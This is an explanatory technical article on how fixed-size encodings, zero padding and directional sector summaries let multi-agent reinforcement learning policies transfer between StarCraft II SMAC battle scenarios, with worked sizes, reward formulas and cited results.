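# Fixed-size state and action encodings for transferring multi-agent policies between StarCraft scenarios

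## SMAC battles and what it means to transfer a policy

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a collection of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II that researchers use to study how teams of agents learn to cooperate. Each agent controls one unit, observes only its own surroundings, and has to win the fight together with the others. Training a team can take millions of game steps. A team trained to fight three against three normally cannot play eight against eight, even if the units and the sensible tactics are the same, because the input and output sizes of its neural network fit only one particular battle.

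Fixed-size encodings get around this by describing the battle and listing the possible actions in a format whose length stays the same however many units take part, so one network can be used in many battles. *Enabling Multi-Agent Transfer Reinforcement Learning via Scenario Independent Representation* (Nipu, Liu and Harris, 2024) argues for reusing what a team has already learned, because learning such tasks from scratch is hard and sometimes infeasible.

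### Policies and shared weights

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward may come long after the action that earned it. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, give the example of an agent that learns a game from wins and losses alone, without being told the correct moves.

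An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action. In SMAC research the policy is usually a neural network, which passes a list of numbers through layers of adjustable weights to produce a score for each possible action. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many games so that the network gives higher scores to actions that led to more reward. An episode is one game from start to finish, and the episode reward, or return, is the sum of the rewards in that game.

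The units in a team usually share one set of weights. Each unit runs its own copy of the network on its own observation, and the copies act differently because their observations differ. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, share weights to speed up learning and add each agent's ID number to its input so that units can take on different roles. An earlier paper, *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, shares one policy among units to encourage cooperation. Sharing also makes transfer easier, because going from three Marines to eight only requires running five more copies of the network. The remaining problem is matching the shape of each copy's input and output between scenarios.

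### How a battle runs

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses only the part of StarCraft II that players call micromanagement, the moment-to-moment handling of units in a fight. It has no economy or construction. Learning agents control one army, with one agent per unit. The game's built-in scripted AI controls the other army at difficulty level 7, "very difficult", and starts each game by ordering its units to attack.

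A scenario is one such battle with fixed armies, and most scenario names list the units. In 3m, three Marines (infantry with rifles) fight three Marines; 8m and 25m are the same battle with more Marines on each side. In 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters. When the sides differ, the learning team comes first in the name, so in 5m_vs_6m it has five Marines against six.

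At every timestep, each agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit within a sight range of 9. The observation does not distinguish a dead teammate from one outside this range. The agent then chooses one action: move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a specific enemy within the shooting range of 6. Because the shooting range is shorter than the sight range, units have to move closer before they can attack. Each enemy has a separate attack action, so the number of actions grows with the size of the opposing army, from 7 in the smallest case to 70 in the largest. A mask marks which actions are valid, and dead units can only do nothing.

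Ordinary StarCraft units return fire without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the learning side, so every shot its units fire comes from the policy. The game ends when one army is dead or the time limit runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

Marines fight better when they focus fire, meaning that several units attack the same enemy so that it dies sooner and stops shooting. Too many attacks on one enemy cause overkill, which is damage beyond what is needed to kill it. On 8m, Samvelyan and colleagues watched trained agents first form a line so that all of them could open fire together, then focus fire without overkill and pull back when badly hurt. These tactics don't seem specific to eight Marines, so transfer between Marine battles looks plausible.

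### Training with more information than play allows

Because training takes place in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use information that the agents will lack later. SMAC provides a global state, a list of numbers describing every unit on the map, for use only during training. During execution, each agent must choose its actions based on the history of its own observations and actions. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

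Many methods train an actor, the policy network that chooses actions, and a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic can use the global state because it is needed only during training, while the actor uses local observations during both training and execution.

QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, gets there without an actor. Each agent's network gives its own actions a value, Q_a, and a mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions into a value for the whole team, Q_tot. The global state sets the mixing network's weights, which cannot be negative, and this guarantees that

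∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's value. If every agent picks its own highest-valued action, together they choose the joint action with the highest team value under QMIX, without needing the mixing network to find it.

### SMAC's rules for evaluation

The main measure in SMAC is the win rate. Rashid and colleagues pause training every 10,000 timesteps and play 32 test games with random exploration switched off. They repeat the whole training five times and report the median. With 32 games, each game changes the win rate by about three percentage points, and the standard error is about nine points for a team that truly wins half its games. Differences between training runs can be far larger. When Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX on 25m twelve times, for ten million timesteps each, the median win rate was 72%, but individual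 runs ranged from 0% to 100%, so a transfer result from a single run would be almost useless in a scenario like that.

The rules also forbid researchers from changing the observation and action spaces, the game mechanics, the map files or the difficulty of the opponent, but allow them to switch certain input features on or off. During test games no agent may use the global state or another agent's observations.

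Fixed-size encodings can conflict with these rules. If an agent computes its encoding from its own observation, the encoding can fairly be treated as part of the policy, with the environment unchanged. That argument fails for an input summed over the whole battlefield, because it gives each agent information that SMAC withholds during play. In either case, it is safer to compare results with a team trained from scratch using the same encoding than with win rates copied from other papers. Copied win rates may also come from a different version of StarCraft II, and the maintainers of *SMAC*, a benchmark from the research group WhiRL, warn on its code page that performance is not always comparable between versions.

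A high win rate in SMAC may not show that a policy uses its observations. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the agent's ID and the current timestep. These blind policies, trained with the actor-critic method MAPPO, did as well on 2s3z and 3s5z as policies with full observations. Each scenario always starts with the same units in the same places, so a memorised sequence of moves often suffices. The blind policies failed entirely on only four maps, including 5m_vs_6m.

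For transfer, then, a high win rate in the scenario where a team trained is weak evidence that its encoding conveys anything useful. Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, a new benchmark that randomises the teams and starting positions in every episode. But *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the original SMAC as a standard testbed.

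### Measuring transfer

Transferring a policy means taking the weights learned in one scenario, the source, and using them in another, the target. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, uses 3m and 8m as sources and 5m_vs_6m as the target. Zero-shot transfer means running the policy in the target with no further training, while fine-tuning means continuing to train it there. The natural baseline for both is a network trained in the target from random weights.

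Let h(t) be a team's performance in the target scenario after t timesteps of training there. Zero-shot performance is h(0) for the transferred policy, which researchers measure with one extra evaluation before that training begins, as in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023). The head start, which the literature calls the jumpstart, is that value minus h(0) for an untrained network.

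Subtracting the return of barely trained agents shows how much the transferred training helped. In *SMAClite* (2023), agents trained in a lightweight imitation of SMAC were tested in the real one without further training, and their mean return beat that of barely trained agents in every scenario. But on bane_vs_bane, a battle of 24 units a side, the barely trained agents already came close to the maximum return of 20, so the trained agents' score alone would exaggerate the benefit of transfer.

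A head start reveals nothing about what happens once training resumes. For speed of learning, the usual measure is the time to threshold, the smallest t at which h(t) reaches a chosen level. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and a different level can change which method looks better. Another option is to compare the areas under the two learning curves, A_transfer and A_scratch. Taylor and Stone define the transfer ratio as

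r = (A_transfer − A_scratch) / A_scratch.

With areas of 1,000 and 500, the ratio is 1.0. If a small fixed reward for every team adds 100 to both areas, the ratio falls to 0.83, even though the learning hasn't changed. The term "transfer ratio" is also ambiguous, since *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it for a ratio of final performances.

Final performance is the level at which learning settles, though it can be hard to tell whether a curve has flattened. Transfer is negative if the transferred team does worse than the team trained from scratch. One experiment can show both positive and negative transfer, because a transferred policy may start well ahead of one trained from scratch and then settle at a lower level, perhaps because behaviour learned in the old scenario is hard to unlearn.

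The measured benefit of transfer also depends on whether the source training is counted. Suppose a team trains for two million timesteps on 3m and then needs one million on 8m to reach a level that takes 2.5 million from scratch. Transfer saves 1.5 million timesteps if only the training on 8m is counted, but it takes half a million more than starting from scratch if the training on 3m is included. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls the first way of counting weak transfer and the second strong transfer. Weak transfer is a reasonable standard when the source policy already exists or will be used for many targets. Strong transfer is the right standard when the only purpose of training on 3m is to get to 8m sooner.

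### Why episode reward and win rate can disagree

All these measures need a number for performance, and in SMAC there are two candidates. Win rate is the official one, but it's a poor signal to learn from. A beginner team that goes from killing two enemies per game to killing six has made real progress, and its win rate may still be zero. SMAC's default training reward therefore gives partial credit. The whole team receives one point for each hit point of damage it deals, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, and SMAC scales the total so that the maximum is about 20:

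episode reward = 20 × (D + 10K + 200W) / (H + 10N + 200).

Here D is the damage dealt, K is the number of kills, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. H is the enemy army's total hit points, and N is the number of enemy units.

A Marine has 45 hit points, so on 8m the denominator is 360 + 80 + 200 = 640. A win always scores 20, since it requires killing every enemy. A team that kills seven of the eight enemies in every game, but loses to the last one without damaging it, earns 385 of the 640 points each time, for a score of 12.0. A second team wins 40% of its games and kills four enemies in each of the others, for an average score of 12.1. The two teams look nearly the same on a chart of episode reward, though their win rates are 0% and 40%.

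Larger armies make this worse, because the bonus for winning stays at 200 while the points for damage and kills grow with every added enemy.

| Scenario | Maximum points before scaling | Score for a win | Score for a loss with one enemy left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 365 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 8m | 640 | 20 | 12.0 |
| 25m | 1,575 | 20 | 16.8 |

To average an episode reward of 12 on 3m, a team must win at least about three games in ten. On 25m, a team can lose every game and still average nearly 12 by killing 17 of the 25 enemies each time. So when a policy moves from a small battle to a large one and its episode reward holds steady or rises, part of the explanation may be that the larger scenario gives losing teams more reward.

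## Why a trained network does not fit a scenario with more units

A standard SMAC network trained on 3m cannot be run on 8m. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), networks trained with QMIX and two other common methods won every game on 2s3z. They have no win rate for 3s5z, the same kind of battle with one more Stalker and two more Zealots on each side, because they had one output per action and 3s5z has more actions.

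The most obvious obstacle is that the lists differ in length between scenarios. A number at the same place in each list can also mean different things, and a larger battle can call for different tactics. A fixed-size encoding can remove the differences in length and meaning, but not the need for different tactics.

### Counting the inputs and outputs

SMAC gives each agent its observation as a list in a fixed order, which *SMAClite* reproduces. The list starts with four numbers indicating whether the unit can move in each direction. The enemies come next, then the teammates, each group ordered by ID number, and the agent's own unit is last.

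With Marines, each enemy takes up five numbers: whether the agent can attack it now, its distance, its relative x and y position, and its health. A teammate also takes up five, except that the first is simply a 1 if the teammate is in sight. The agent's own Marine adds only its health. Units that are dead or out of sight leave zeros behind, so the list keeps its length throughout a game. For A allied Marines, including the agent itself, and E enemy Marines,

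observation length = 4 + 5E + 5(A − 1) + 1.

With n Marines on each side, this comes to 10n numbers, or 30 for 3m, 80 for 8m and 250 for 25m. Nipu and colleagues report the same sizes.

Stalkers and Zealots have shields, which add one number per unit, and in an army with several unit types each unit also needs one flag per type. In 2s3z each enemy and teammate therefore takes up eight numbers and the agent's own unit four, for a total of 4 + 40 + 32 + 4 = 80. The GitHub user poyobe (2024) worked through the same sum for SMAClite in *In which order are the actions and observations stored in the vectors*, after struggling to find out what each number represented.

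These totals leave out the terrain around each agent and the last actions of teammates in view, which agents also see according to the SMAC paper by Samvelyan and colleagues. Terrain readings have a fixed length, but including last actions would make observations grow much faster with the number of units. If each teammate's last action took up one number per possible action, an observation on 8m would grow from 80 numbers to 178, and one on 25m from 250 to 994.

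The number of actions is simpler. Every agent has six basic actions (four moves, stop, and the "do nothing" of dead units) and one attack per enemy:

number of actions = 6 + E.

This gives 9 actions in 3m, 14 in 8m and 31 in 25m. The most in any SMAC scenario is 70, in 2c_vs_64zg, where two Colossi (tall walking machines) face 64 Zerglings (small, fast melee creatures).

The global state grows fastest. For each allied Marine it holds health, position (two numbers) and cooldown, the time until the unit can fire again. Each enemy adds health and position. The state also records every agent's last action as a one-hot list, which has a 1 for the chosen action and a 0 for every other. An extra enemy lengthens all of these lists, and an extra ally adds another list, so

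state length = 4A + 3E + A(6 + E).

With n Marines on each side, the state length is n² + 13n. The formulas match the sizes for 3m, 8m and 2s3z in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), once the shield and type features of 2s3z are added. They also match the sizes for 27m_vs_30m in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The state length for 25m below comes from the formula alone.

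| Scenario | Observation | Actions | Global state | Last actions within the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 30 | 9 | 48 | 27 |
| 8m | 80 | 14 | 168 | 112 |
| 25m | 250 | 31 | 950 | 775 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 285 | 36 | 1,170 | 972 |
| 2s3z | 80 | 11 | 120 | 55 |

From 3m to 25m, the armies and the observation grow about eightfold, while the global state grows about twentyfold. On 25m, more than four fifths of the state consists of the agents' actions from the previous step.

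### Which weights stop fitting

The first layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f:

h = f(Wx + b).

The first layer's weight matrix W needs one column for every number in its input x, and the last layer needs one row of weights for every action. The agent network of Samvelyan and colleagues has two fully connected layers and, between them, a recurrent layer with 64 hidden units that carries information from one timestep to the next. Suppose the first layer also has 64 hidden units and reads only the observation. W then has 64 × 30 weights in 3m and 64 × 80 in 8m, and the last layer grows from 9 × 64 to 14 × 64. The W trained in 3m has 30 columns, so it can't multiply the 80 numbers observed in 8m, and the program stops with an error.

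QMIX adds two more inputs that depend on the size of the armies. Rashid and colleagues feed each agent's network the agent's last action, and its ID when the agents share weights. If both are one-hot lists, the input for n Marines a side has 10n + (6 + n) + n = 12n + 6 numbers: 42 in 3m, 102 in 8m and 306 in 25m. Even if the observation had a fixed length, the last action and ID would therefore need one too, or would have to be removed.

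Most of the weights keep their shape when the number of units changes. The recurrent layer, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), has three sets of weights for its input and three for its memory. Each set is 64 × 64, so the layer has 24,576 weights in every scenario. With 42 inputs and 9 actions, the 3m network has 2,688 weights in its first layer and 576 in its last, so almost nine tenths of its weights would fit 8m unchanged.

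A network that keeps that middle layer but has new layers on either side of it has no useful zero-shot behaviour. The middle layer learned to work with the signals from the old first layer, and a new first layer with random weights produces different ones. The network might still learn faster than one trained from scratch, but only after the new layers have learned to work with the old one.

### Critics and mixing networks

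Networks used only for training have the same problem, often to a greater degree. A critic that reads the global state needs 48 inputs for 3m and 950 for 25m, so a first layer of 64 neurons has 3,072 weights for 3m and 60,800 for 25m.

A critic that scored every combination of the team's actions separately would scale far worse. Three agents with 9 actions each have 729 combinations, while eight agents with 14 actions each have about 1.5 billion. Rashid and colleagues give this exponential growth as the reason a fully centralised value function is impractical for large teams.

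QMIX avoids the combinations by giving its mixing network just one number per agent, the value of that agent's chosen action. With these numbers in a list q, the mixing network computes

Q_tot = w₂ · f(W₁q + b₁) + b₂.

The weights and constants come from hypernetworks, which are separate networks that take the global state as input and output the parameters of another network. W₁ needs one column per agent, so the hypernetwork that produces it must output more numbers for a larger team. The hypernetwork's input also grows with the number of units, because it includes the whole state.

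*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack* uses a mixing layer of 32 units and hypernetworks with 64 hidden units. The hypernetwork that produces W₁ therefore outputs 96 numbers in 3m, 256 in 8m and 800 in 25m. Excluding biases, it has 9,216 weights in 3m and 112,000 in 25m. The other hypernetworks have outputs of a fixed size, but their input is the same state, which grows with the number of units in the scenario.

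Agents can play without the mixing network or the critic, so a size mismatch in either doesn't affect zero-shot transfer. Fine-tuning needs one of them, and if the old one doesn't fit, the transferred policy has to learn with a new, untrained one. Its early estimates are close to noise and could push the policy away from useful behaviour before they improve. An encoding that covers only the observation therefore solves less of the problem for fine-tuning than for zero-shot play.

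### Equal length with different meanings

Even when the shapes match, a network can play badly in the new scenario. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* tests a network whose outputs adapt to the number of enemies. After training on 2s3z, it won 49.7% of its games on 3s5z with no further training. Without the mask that limits which units the network relates to one another, the win rate on 3s5z was 0.0%.

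An ordinary network can go wrong when its old weights are given new inputs that happen to have the right length. Observations in 8m and 2s3z both have 80 numbers, so a first layer trained on one accepts the other without an error. The match is a coincidence, since eight enemies with five numbers each take up as much space as five enemies with eight numbers each. The two lists of enemies start and end at the same positions, but almost every position in between holds a different feature or describes a different enemy.

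Counting positions from 0 and units from 1, some of the entries are:

| Position | 3m | 8m | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can the agent attack enemy 1? | Can the agent attack enemy 1? | Can the agent attack enemy 1? |
| 9 | Can the agent attack enemy 2? | Can the agent attack enemy 2? | Shield of enemy 1 |
| 19 | Is teammate 1 in sight? | Can the agent attack enemy 4? | A unit-type flag of enemy 2 |
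| 29 | The agent's own health | Can the agent attack enemy 6? | Distance to enemy 4 |
| 79 | (none) | The agent's own health | A unit-type flag of the agent |

The number of actions would reveal the mismatch between 8m and 2s3z, since 8m has 14 and 2s3z has 11. But that is also luck, because 8m, 3s5z and 6h_vs_8z (six Hydralisks, which shoot, against eight Zealots) all have eight enemies and therefore 14 actions, although their armies have little in common. Matching lengths are therefore not evidence that two scenarios share a format.

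The problem arises even when the unit types are familiar. In 3m, a 1 at position 19 of the observation means that a teammate is nearby, but in 8m it means that the fourth enemy is within shooting range. A network trained on 3m therefore applies the weights it learned for a nearby teammate to an enemy it can shoot.

Cutting the 8m observation down to its first 30 numbers wouldn't help, because those numbers describe only the possible moves, five enemies and the first feature of a sixth. They leave out all the teammates and the agent's own health. Padding the end of a 3m observation with zeros would make it as long as one from 8m, but position 19 would still describe a teammate. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) gives both the size and the meaning of observations and actions as reasons why policies cannot transfer between maps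 in standard SMAC.

A network trained with only one unit type also does not fit scenarios with mixed armies. SMAC divides a unit's health by the maximum for its type, so a value of 0.5 means 22.5 hit points for a Marine and a different amount for a Zealot. Because 3m has only one unit type, its observations contain no type flags, and a network trained there has not learned how to respond to them.

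### Attack actions and arbitrary numbers

Each of the network's outputs also corresponds to a specific action. SMAC numbers the six basic actions from 0 to 5 and the attacks from 6 up, so "attack enemy 4" is action 9. That action doesn't exist in 3m, where the last action is number 8. To run in 8m, a 3m network needs five more rows of weights, for attacks it has never made.

A mask only partly solves the problem of moving a network to a scenario with fewer units. An 8m network has five more attack outputs than 3m needs, and a mask could block them. This would fix the length of the action encoding, but the three remaining outputs would still refer to whichever Marines have the IDs 1, 2 and 3.

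Those IDs have no tactical meaning, so enemy 1 need not be the closest or weakest enemy. Within one scenario, a policy can still learn to use them, for example by attacking enemy 1 first because that enemy always starts in a convenient spot. The blind policies of Ellis and colleagues succeeded on some maps through this kind of memorised play, but there is no reason to expect it to work in a scenario where enemy 1 starts somewhere else.

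Swapping the IDs of two identical Marines moves ten numbers in the observation and changes what two of the actions do, even though nothing changes on the battlefield. Eight enemies can be listed in 40,320 orders that all describe the same situation. A fully connected network has separate weights for each place in the list, so learning to finish off a wounded enemy in place 1 doesn't automatically teach it to do so in place 2. Entity-based networks avoid this by using the same weights for every unit.

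One good argument for keeping the numbers is that the whole team shares them, even though they are arbitrary. Enemy 3 is the same Marine for every agent. If every agent attacked the lowest-numbered enemy within range, agents with the same enemies in range would focus fire without exchanging messages. An encoding that discards the numbers makes transfer easier but removes this simple way of agreeing on a target.

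In mixed armies, the same action can mean different things for different teammates. In the scenario MMM, a Medivac, which is a flying unit that heals, uses the target actions to choose a teammate to heal, while the Marines use them to choose an enemy to attack. A network with shared weights has to distinguish these cases by the unit's type or ID.

### Tactics that change with the battle

Even if an encoding gave every input and output the same length and meaning in every scenario, a policy could still fail because tactics that worked in the old scenario can work badly in the new one.

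Even in battles between Marines alone, the best way to choose targets depends on the number of units. Suppose that all Marines attack the same enemy and that each shot removes 6 of a Marine's 45 hit points. Three Marines need three volleys for a kill and waste 9 of their 54 points of damage. Eight Marines kill with one volley and waste only 3 of 48. If 25 Marines fire at once, they deal 150 points of damage to a target with 45 hit points, which wastes 70% of it. They would do better to split up and attack several enemies. A policy trained on 3m has never had enough Marines to learn that, even if its inputs clearly show how many are nearby.

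In a larger scenario, the network's inputs may also take values that never occurred in training. A count of nearby enemies means the same thing in 3m and 25m, but in 3m it never goes above three. How a network trained on 3m responds to a count of 20 depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Other pairs of scenarios can require nearly opposite tactics, as several examples in the SMAC documentation show. In so_many_banelings, seven Zealots face 32 Banelings, which explode on contact and damage everything around them, so the Zealots should spread out as far as they can. In corridor, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and should stand together to block a narrow passage. A policy that had learned to win one of these battles would start the other with the wrong tactic.

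Some battles also require more memory than others. Samvelyan and colleagues trained QMIX agents with and without the recurrent layer. The agents did not need it on 3s5z, but it was crucial on 3s_vs_5z, where three Stalkers have to kite five Zealots. They spend most of the game alternately retreating and shooting, so that the Zealots keep chasing but rarely get to strike. Training on 3s5z would put little pressure on a network to learn to use its memory this way, even though its recurrent layer has the right shape for both scenarios.

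A transferred policy can therefore do badly even when the encoding is adequate. Training a new network in the target scenario with the same encoding helps to find the cause. If that network learns to win, the encoding carries enough information for the battle, and the transferred policy more likely failed because of tactics learned in the original scenario or unfamiliar input values. If the new network also fails, the encoding may have left out something the agents need, or the training may have been too short.

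## Padding and summaries by direction

The simplest fixed-size encoding pads the lists of every smaller scenario with zeros to the length of the largest scenario's. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) studied zero padding for the related problem of games whose agents have observations and action lists of different lengths. They pad every observation to the length of the longest. The network has as many outputs as the longest action list, and agents with fewer actions ignore the extra outputs. They prove that if each observation also includes a tag identifying the agent, one network can represent the best policy for every agent.

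The argument also works with scenarios in place of agents. With a tag for the scenario, one padded network could in principle represent the best policies for 3m, 8m and 25m. But a lookup table with a separate section for each scenario would also satisfy the proof, and it would be useless in any scenario it didn't include.

### Empty slots and a hard maximum

In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco pad the observations and actions of all their SMAC maps to the size of 27m_vs_30m, which by the Marine formula is 285 numbers and 36 actions. An agent in 3m fills only 30 of the 285 places, so 89% of its input is always zero, and it can never use 27 of its 36 actions. In 8m, 72% of the input is always zero. Pantè and colleagues warn that these extra entries are distractors that can make training less efficient.

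Padding also sets a hard maximum. *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also uses zero-filled vectors in SMAC, explicitly assumes that the maximum number of agents is known beforehand. Vectors sized for 27m_vs_30m, the SMAC map with the most agents, are still too short for some other maps. With its 64 Zerglings, 2c_vs_64zg requires 70 actions and, counted the same way, an observation of 332 numbers. An observation on bane_vs_bane needs 336 because it also includes type flags for each unit, though the map has fewer units than 27m_vs_30m. Neither map is among the 15 that Pantè and colleagues used.

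A fixed-size encoding can handle more units than it has room for by dropping some of them. In *LAMARL* (2025), each robot's input has room for a fixed number of neighbours. Zeros fill any empty slots, and if there are too many neighbours, the input includes only the nearest ones. A SMAC policy built this way could run in a battle of any size, but a Marine facing a large army would ignore the more distant enemies.

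Zero is a convenient filler because the network has to handle empty slots anyway. *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that SMAC already uses zeros for units that an agent can't observe. A padded 3m is in effect a battle against 30 Marines, 27 of which the agents never observe.

### Weights that training never reaches

The more serious trouble comes when those missing units do show up. For a single training example, the weight from input j to hidden unit i changes by

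ΔW_ij = −α · δ_i · x_j,

where α is the learning rate, δ_i is the error signal at the hidden unit and x_j is the input. If x_j is zero in every game, the change is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value.

If a designer pads 3m to the size of 8m, with room for eight enemies and seven teammates, and every unit keeps its place in the list, 50 of the 80 inputs stay at zero throughout training on 3m. With 64 hidden units, 3,200 of the first layer's 5,120 weights therefore stay at their random initial values. When a fourth enemy comes into view in 8m, its five numbers pass through these random weights and disturb the signals that the rest of the network was trained to use. Setting the unused weights to zero before the transfer would remove the disturbance, but the agent would then not react to the fourth enemy.

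The outputs have the same weakness. In 3m, the mask rules out attacks on enemies 4 to 8, so those five outputs get no feedback. In 8m, the mask allows those attacks, so the agent chooses among targets using three trained scores and five that are more or less random.

None of this happens when a policy moves from a large battle to a small one, or when the training scenarios together fill all the slots. Padding should therefore work better for a policy trained on many maps than for one transferred directly from 3m to 8m.

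### What padded policies achieved

Meng, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Pre-trained Multi-Agent Decision Transformer*, trained such a many-map policy. Their model, MADT, is a transformer network that processes one agent's recent timesteps as a sequence. It first learns by imitation from recorded games of teams trained with MAPPO, and can then continue with reinforcement learning. To fit several SMAC maps into one model, they add zeros to the end of each feature list and pass the result through fully connected layers into a smaller common space. A mask sets the probability of every unavailable action to zero during training and play. Each agent's input includes its ID, and they scale the rewards of different maps to the same range so that no map dominates.

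After pretraining on recorded games from five small maps, the model reached higher returns on those maps than a model trained from scratch when each was limited to 2.5 million further steps of play. For a zero-shot test, Meng and colleagues trained on 3m, 3s_vs_3z, 2m_vs_1z and 2s_vs_1sc (two Stalkers against a Spine Crawler, a defensive structure) and held out 3s_vs_4z. Performance also improved on the held-out map, which they call surprising.

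It is surprising, given the encoding. None of the four training maps has more than three enemies, so "attack enemy 4" had never been a legal action and nothing had trained its output. In SMAC's usual order, the fourth Zealot's numbers also start where 3s_vs_3z lists the first teammate. But the result is an average return on one map, and return can be high without wins. A Zealot has 100 hit points and 50 points of shield, so a team that kills three Zealots and never touches the fourth scores

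20 × (450 + 30) / (600 + 40 + 200) ≈ 11.4.

The held-out map is also just 3s_vs_3z with one more Zealot, so the result is evidence of little more than some behaviour carrying over between very similar maps.

Padding did poorly in a far larger test. In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained MADT and their own model on recorded games from 11 SMAC maps, then ran both, without further training, on 60 new maps that combined units in different numbers. MaskMA scores each attack from the features of both the attacker and the target, so it can handle any number of enemies without a padded action list.

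| Win rate | MADT (padded) | MaskMA |
|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m (training map) | 86% | 84% |
| 8m_vs_9m (training map) | 88% | 87% |
| 3s5z (training map) | 16% | 99% |
| corridor (training map) | 22% | 95% |
| Average of 11 training maps | 52% | 89% |
| Average of 60 new maps | 44% | 78% |

Most of MADT's deficit relative to MaskMA was already present on the training maps. Its win rate fell eight points between those maps and the new ones, while MaskMA's fell almost twelve. The size of these drops means little because the new maps may be easier or harder than the old, but transfer can't explain why MADT won only 16% of its games on a map it trained on. Perhaps a single set of weights could not easily fit so many formats. MADT did as well as MaskMA on the two Marine maps.

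Liu and colleagues blame the action list, where the same output can mean different things on different maps, and one of their experiments supports this. They gave MaskMA a masked action list of maximum length and left the rest of the model unchanged, so the input still described each unit separately. Its average on the training maps fell from 89% to 40%, which suggests that padded outputs can greatly reduce performance even when the input isn't padded. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of scoring an attack without directly using information about its target, since MaskMA's own method fixes both problems.

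Pantè and colleagues trained padded MAPPO teams on a curriculum of 16 tasks, with ten million steps on each, and then fine-tuned them for another ten million on maps outside every curriculum. They didn't try zero-shot transfer, which they considered unlikely to succeed in SMAC. In their own method, a model that takes video as input picks the next task based on recorded games. The alternatives were a version of that model without the video, random choice, and two formulas that estimate how much the team could still learn from each task.

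| Training before the target map | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| Random tasks | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Tasks chosen without video | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Tasks chosen by formula (better of two) | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Tasks chosen from video | 53% | 84% | 76% |

These win rates are against the game's AI at level 5, which the agents found harder than the usual level 7. A padded network can benefit greatly from earlier training on other maps. There was also negative transfer, since the teams whose tasks came from a formula had much lower win rates than the team trained from scratch. On the Marine map, the differences among the highest win rates are too small to trust, because the 95% interval for training from scratch is 40% plus or minus 36 points.

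Teams trained from scratch with settings tuned separately for each map beat the video curriculum on two of the three maps, but finding those settings took about 100 times as many steps as the curriculum. Every map had the same padding, so the comparison can't show how much the padding itself hurt performance.

### Eight directions instead of a list of units

A sector summary avoids slots. In *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning*, which predates SMAC and uses the original StarCraft, Shao, Zhu and Zhao divide the area around a unit into eight equal sectors. They describe the contents of each sector with a few totals, so the number of inputs stays the same even if ten more Zerglings appear.

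Each other unit first gets a value that depends on its distance d from the agent and on the agent's sight range D:

v(d) = 1 − 0.95 · d/D if d ≤ D, and 0.05 if d > D.

Shao and colleagues call v distance information, though it measures closeness. It is 1 for a unit right beside the agent and falls linearly to 0.05 at the edge of sight. For each of eight sectors, they record the sum and maximum of v over friendly units, and the same two numbers for enemy units, which makes 32 numbers. Eight more give the closeness of obstacles in each direction. The agent's own hit points and weapon cooldown bring the total to 42.

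The full input has 93 numbers: 42 from the current step, 42 from the previous step, and nine that one-hot encode the agent's last action. The nine actions are eight moves and a single attack, which always targets the weakest enemy in range. The network has no recurrent layer, so the previous step is its only memory. Comparing the two steps can show, for example, that the enemies to the north are getting closer. With 100 hidden neurons and nine outputs, the network has 10,200 weights, not counting biases, whether it controls a Marine in a team of five or forty.

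Why record both a sum and a maximum? Take two enemies in the same sector, one at a distance of 0.2D and the other at 0.8D. Their values are 0.81 and 0.24, and the sum is 1.05. If both stand at 0.5D instead, each has a value of 0.525, and the sum is again 1.05. In general, k visible units whose distances add up to S have the sum

k − 0.95 · S/D,

so groups of equal size and equal total distance look the same. The maximum separates the two cases, since it is 0.81 in the first and 0.525 in the second. For a Marine with a sight range of 7, that is the difference between a Zergling 1.4 away, almost close enough to bite, and one that is still 3.5 away.

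Different groups of units can produce the same two numbers. Enemies at 0.2D, 0.5D and 0.8D, for example, have the same sum and maximum as enemies at 0.2D, 0.65D and 0.65D. This loss is probably harmless, but the summary also leaves out the health and type of every other unit, which matters more. An agent can't see that an enemy is nearly dead, so it depends on the built-in choice of the weakest target to finish that enemy off. The borders between sectors are also sharp, so a unit that takes one step across a border moves entirely from one pair of inputs to another.

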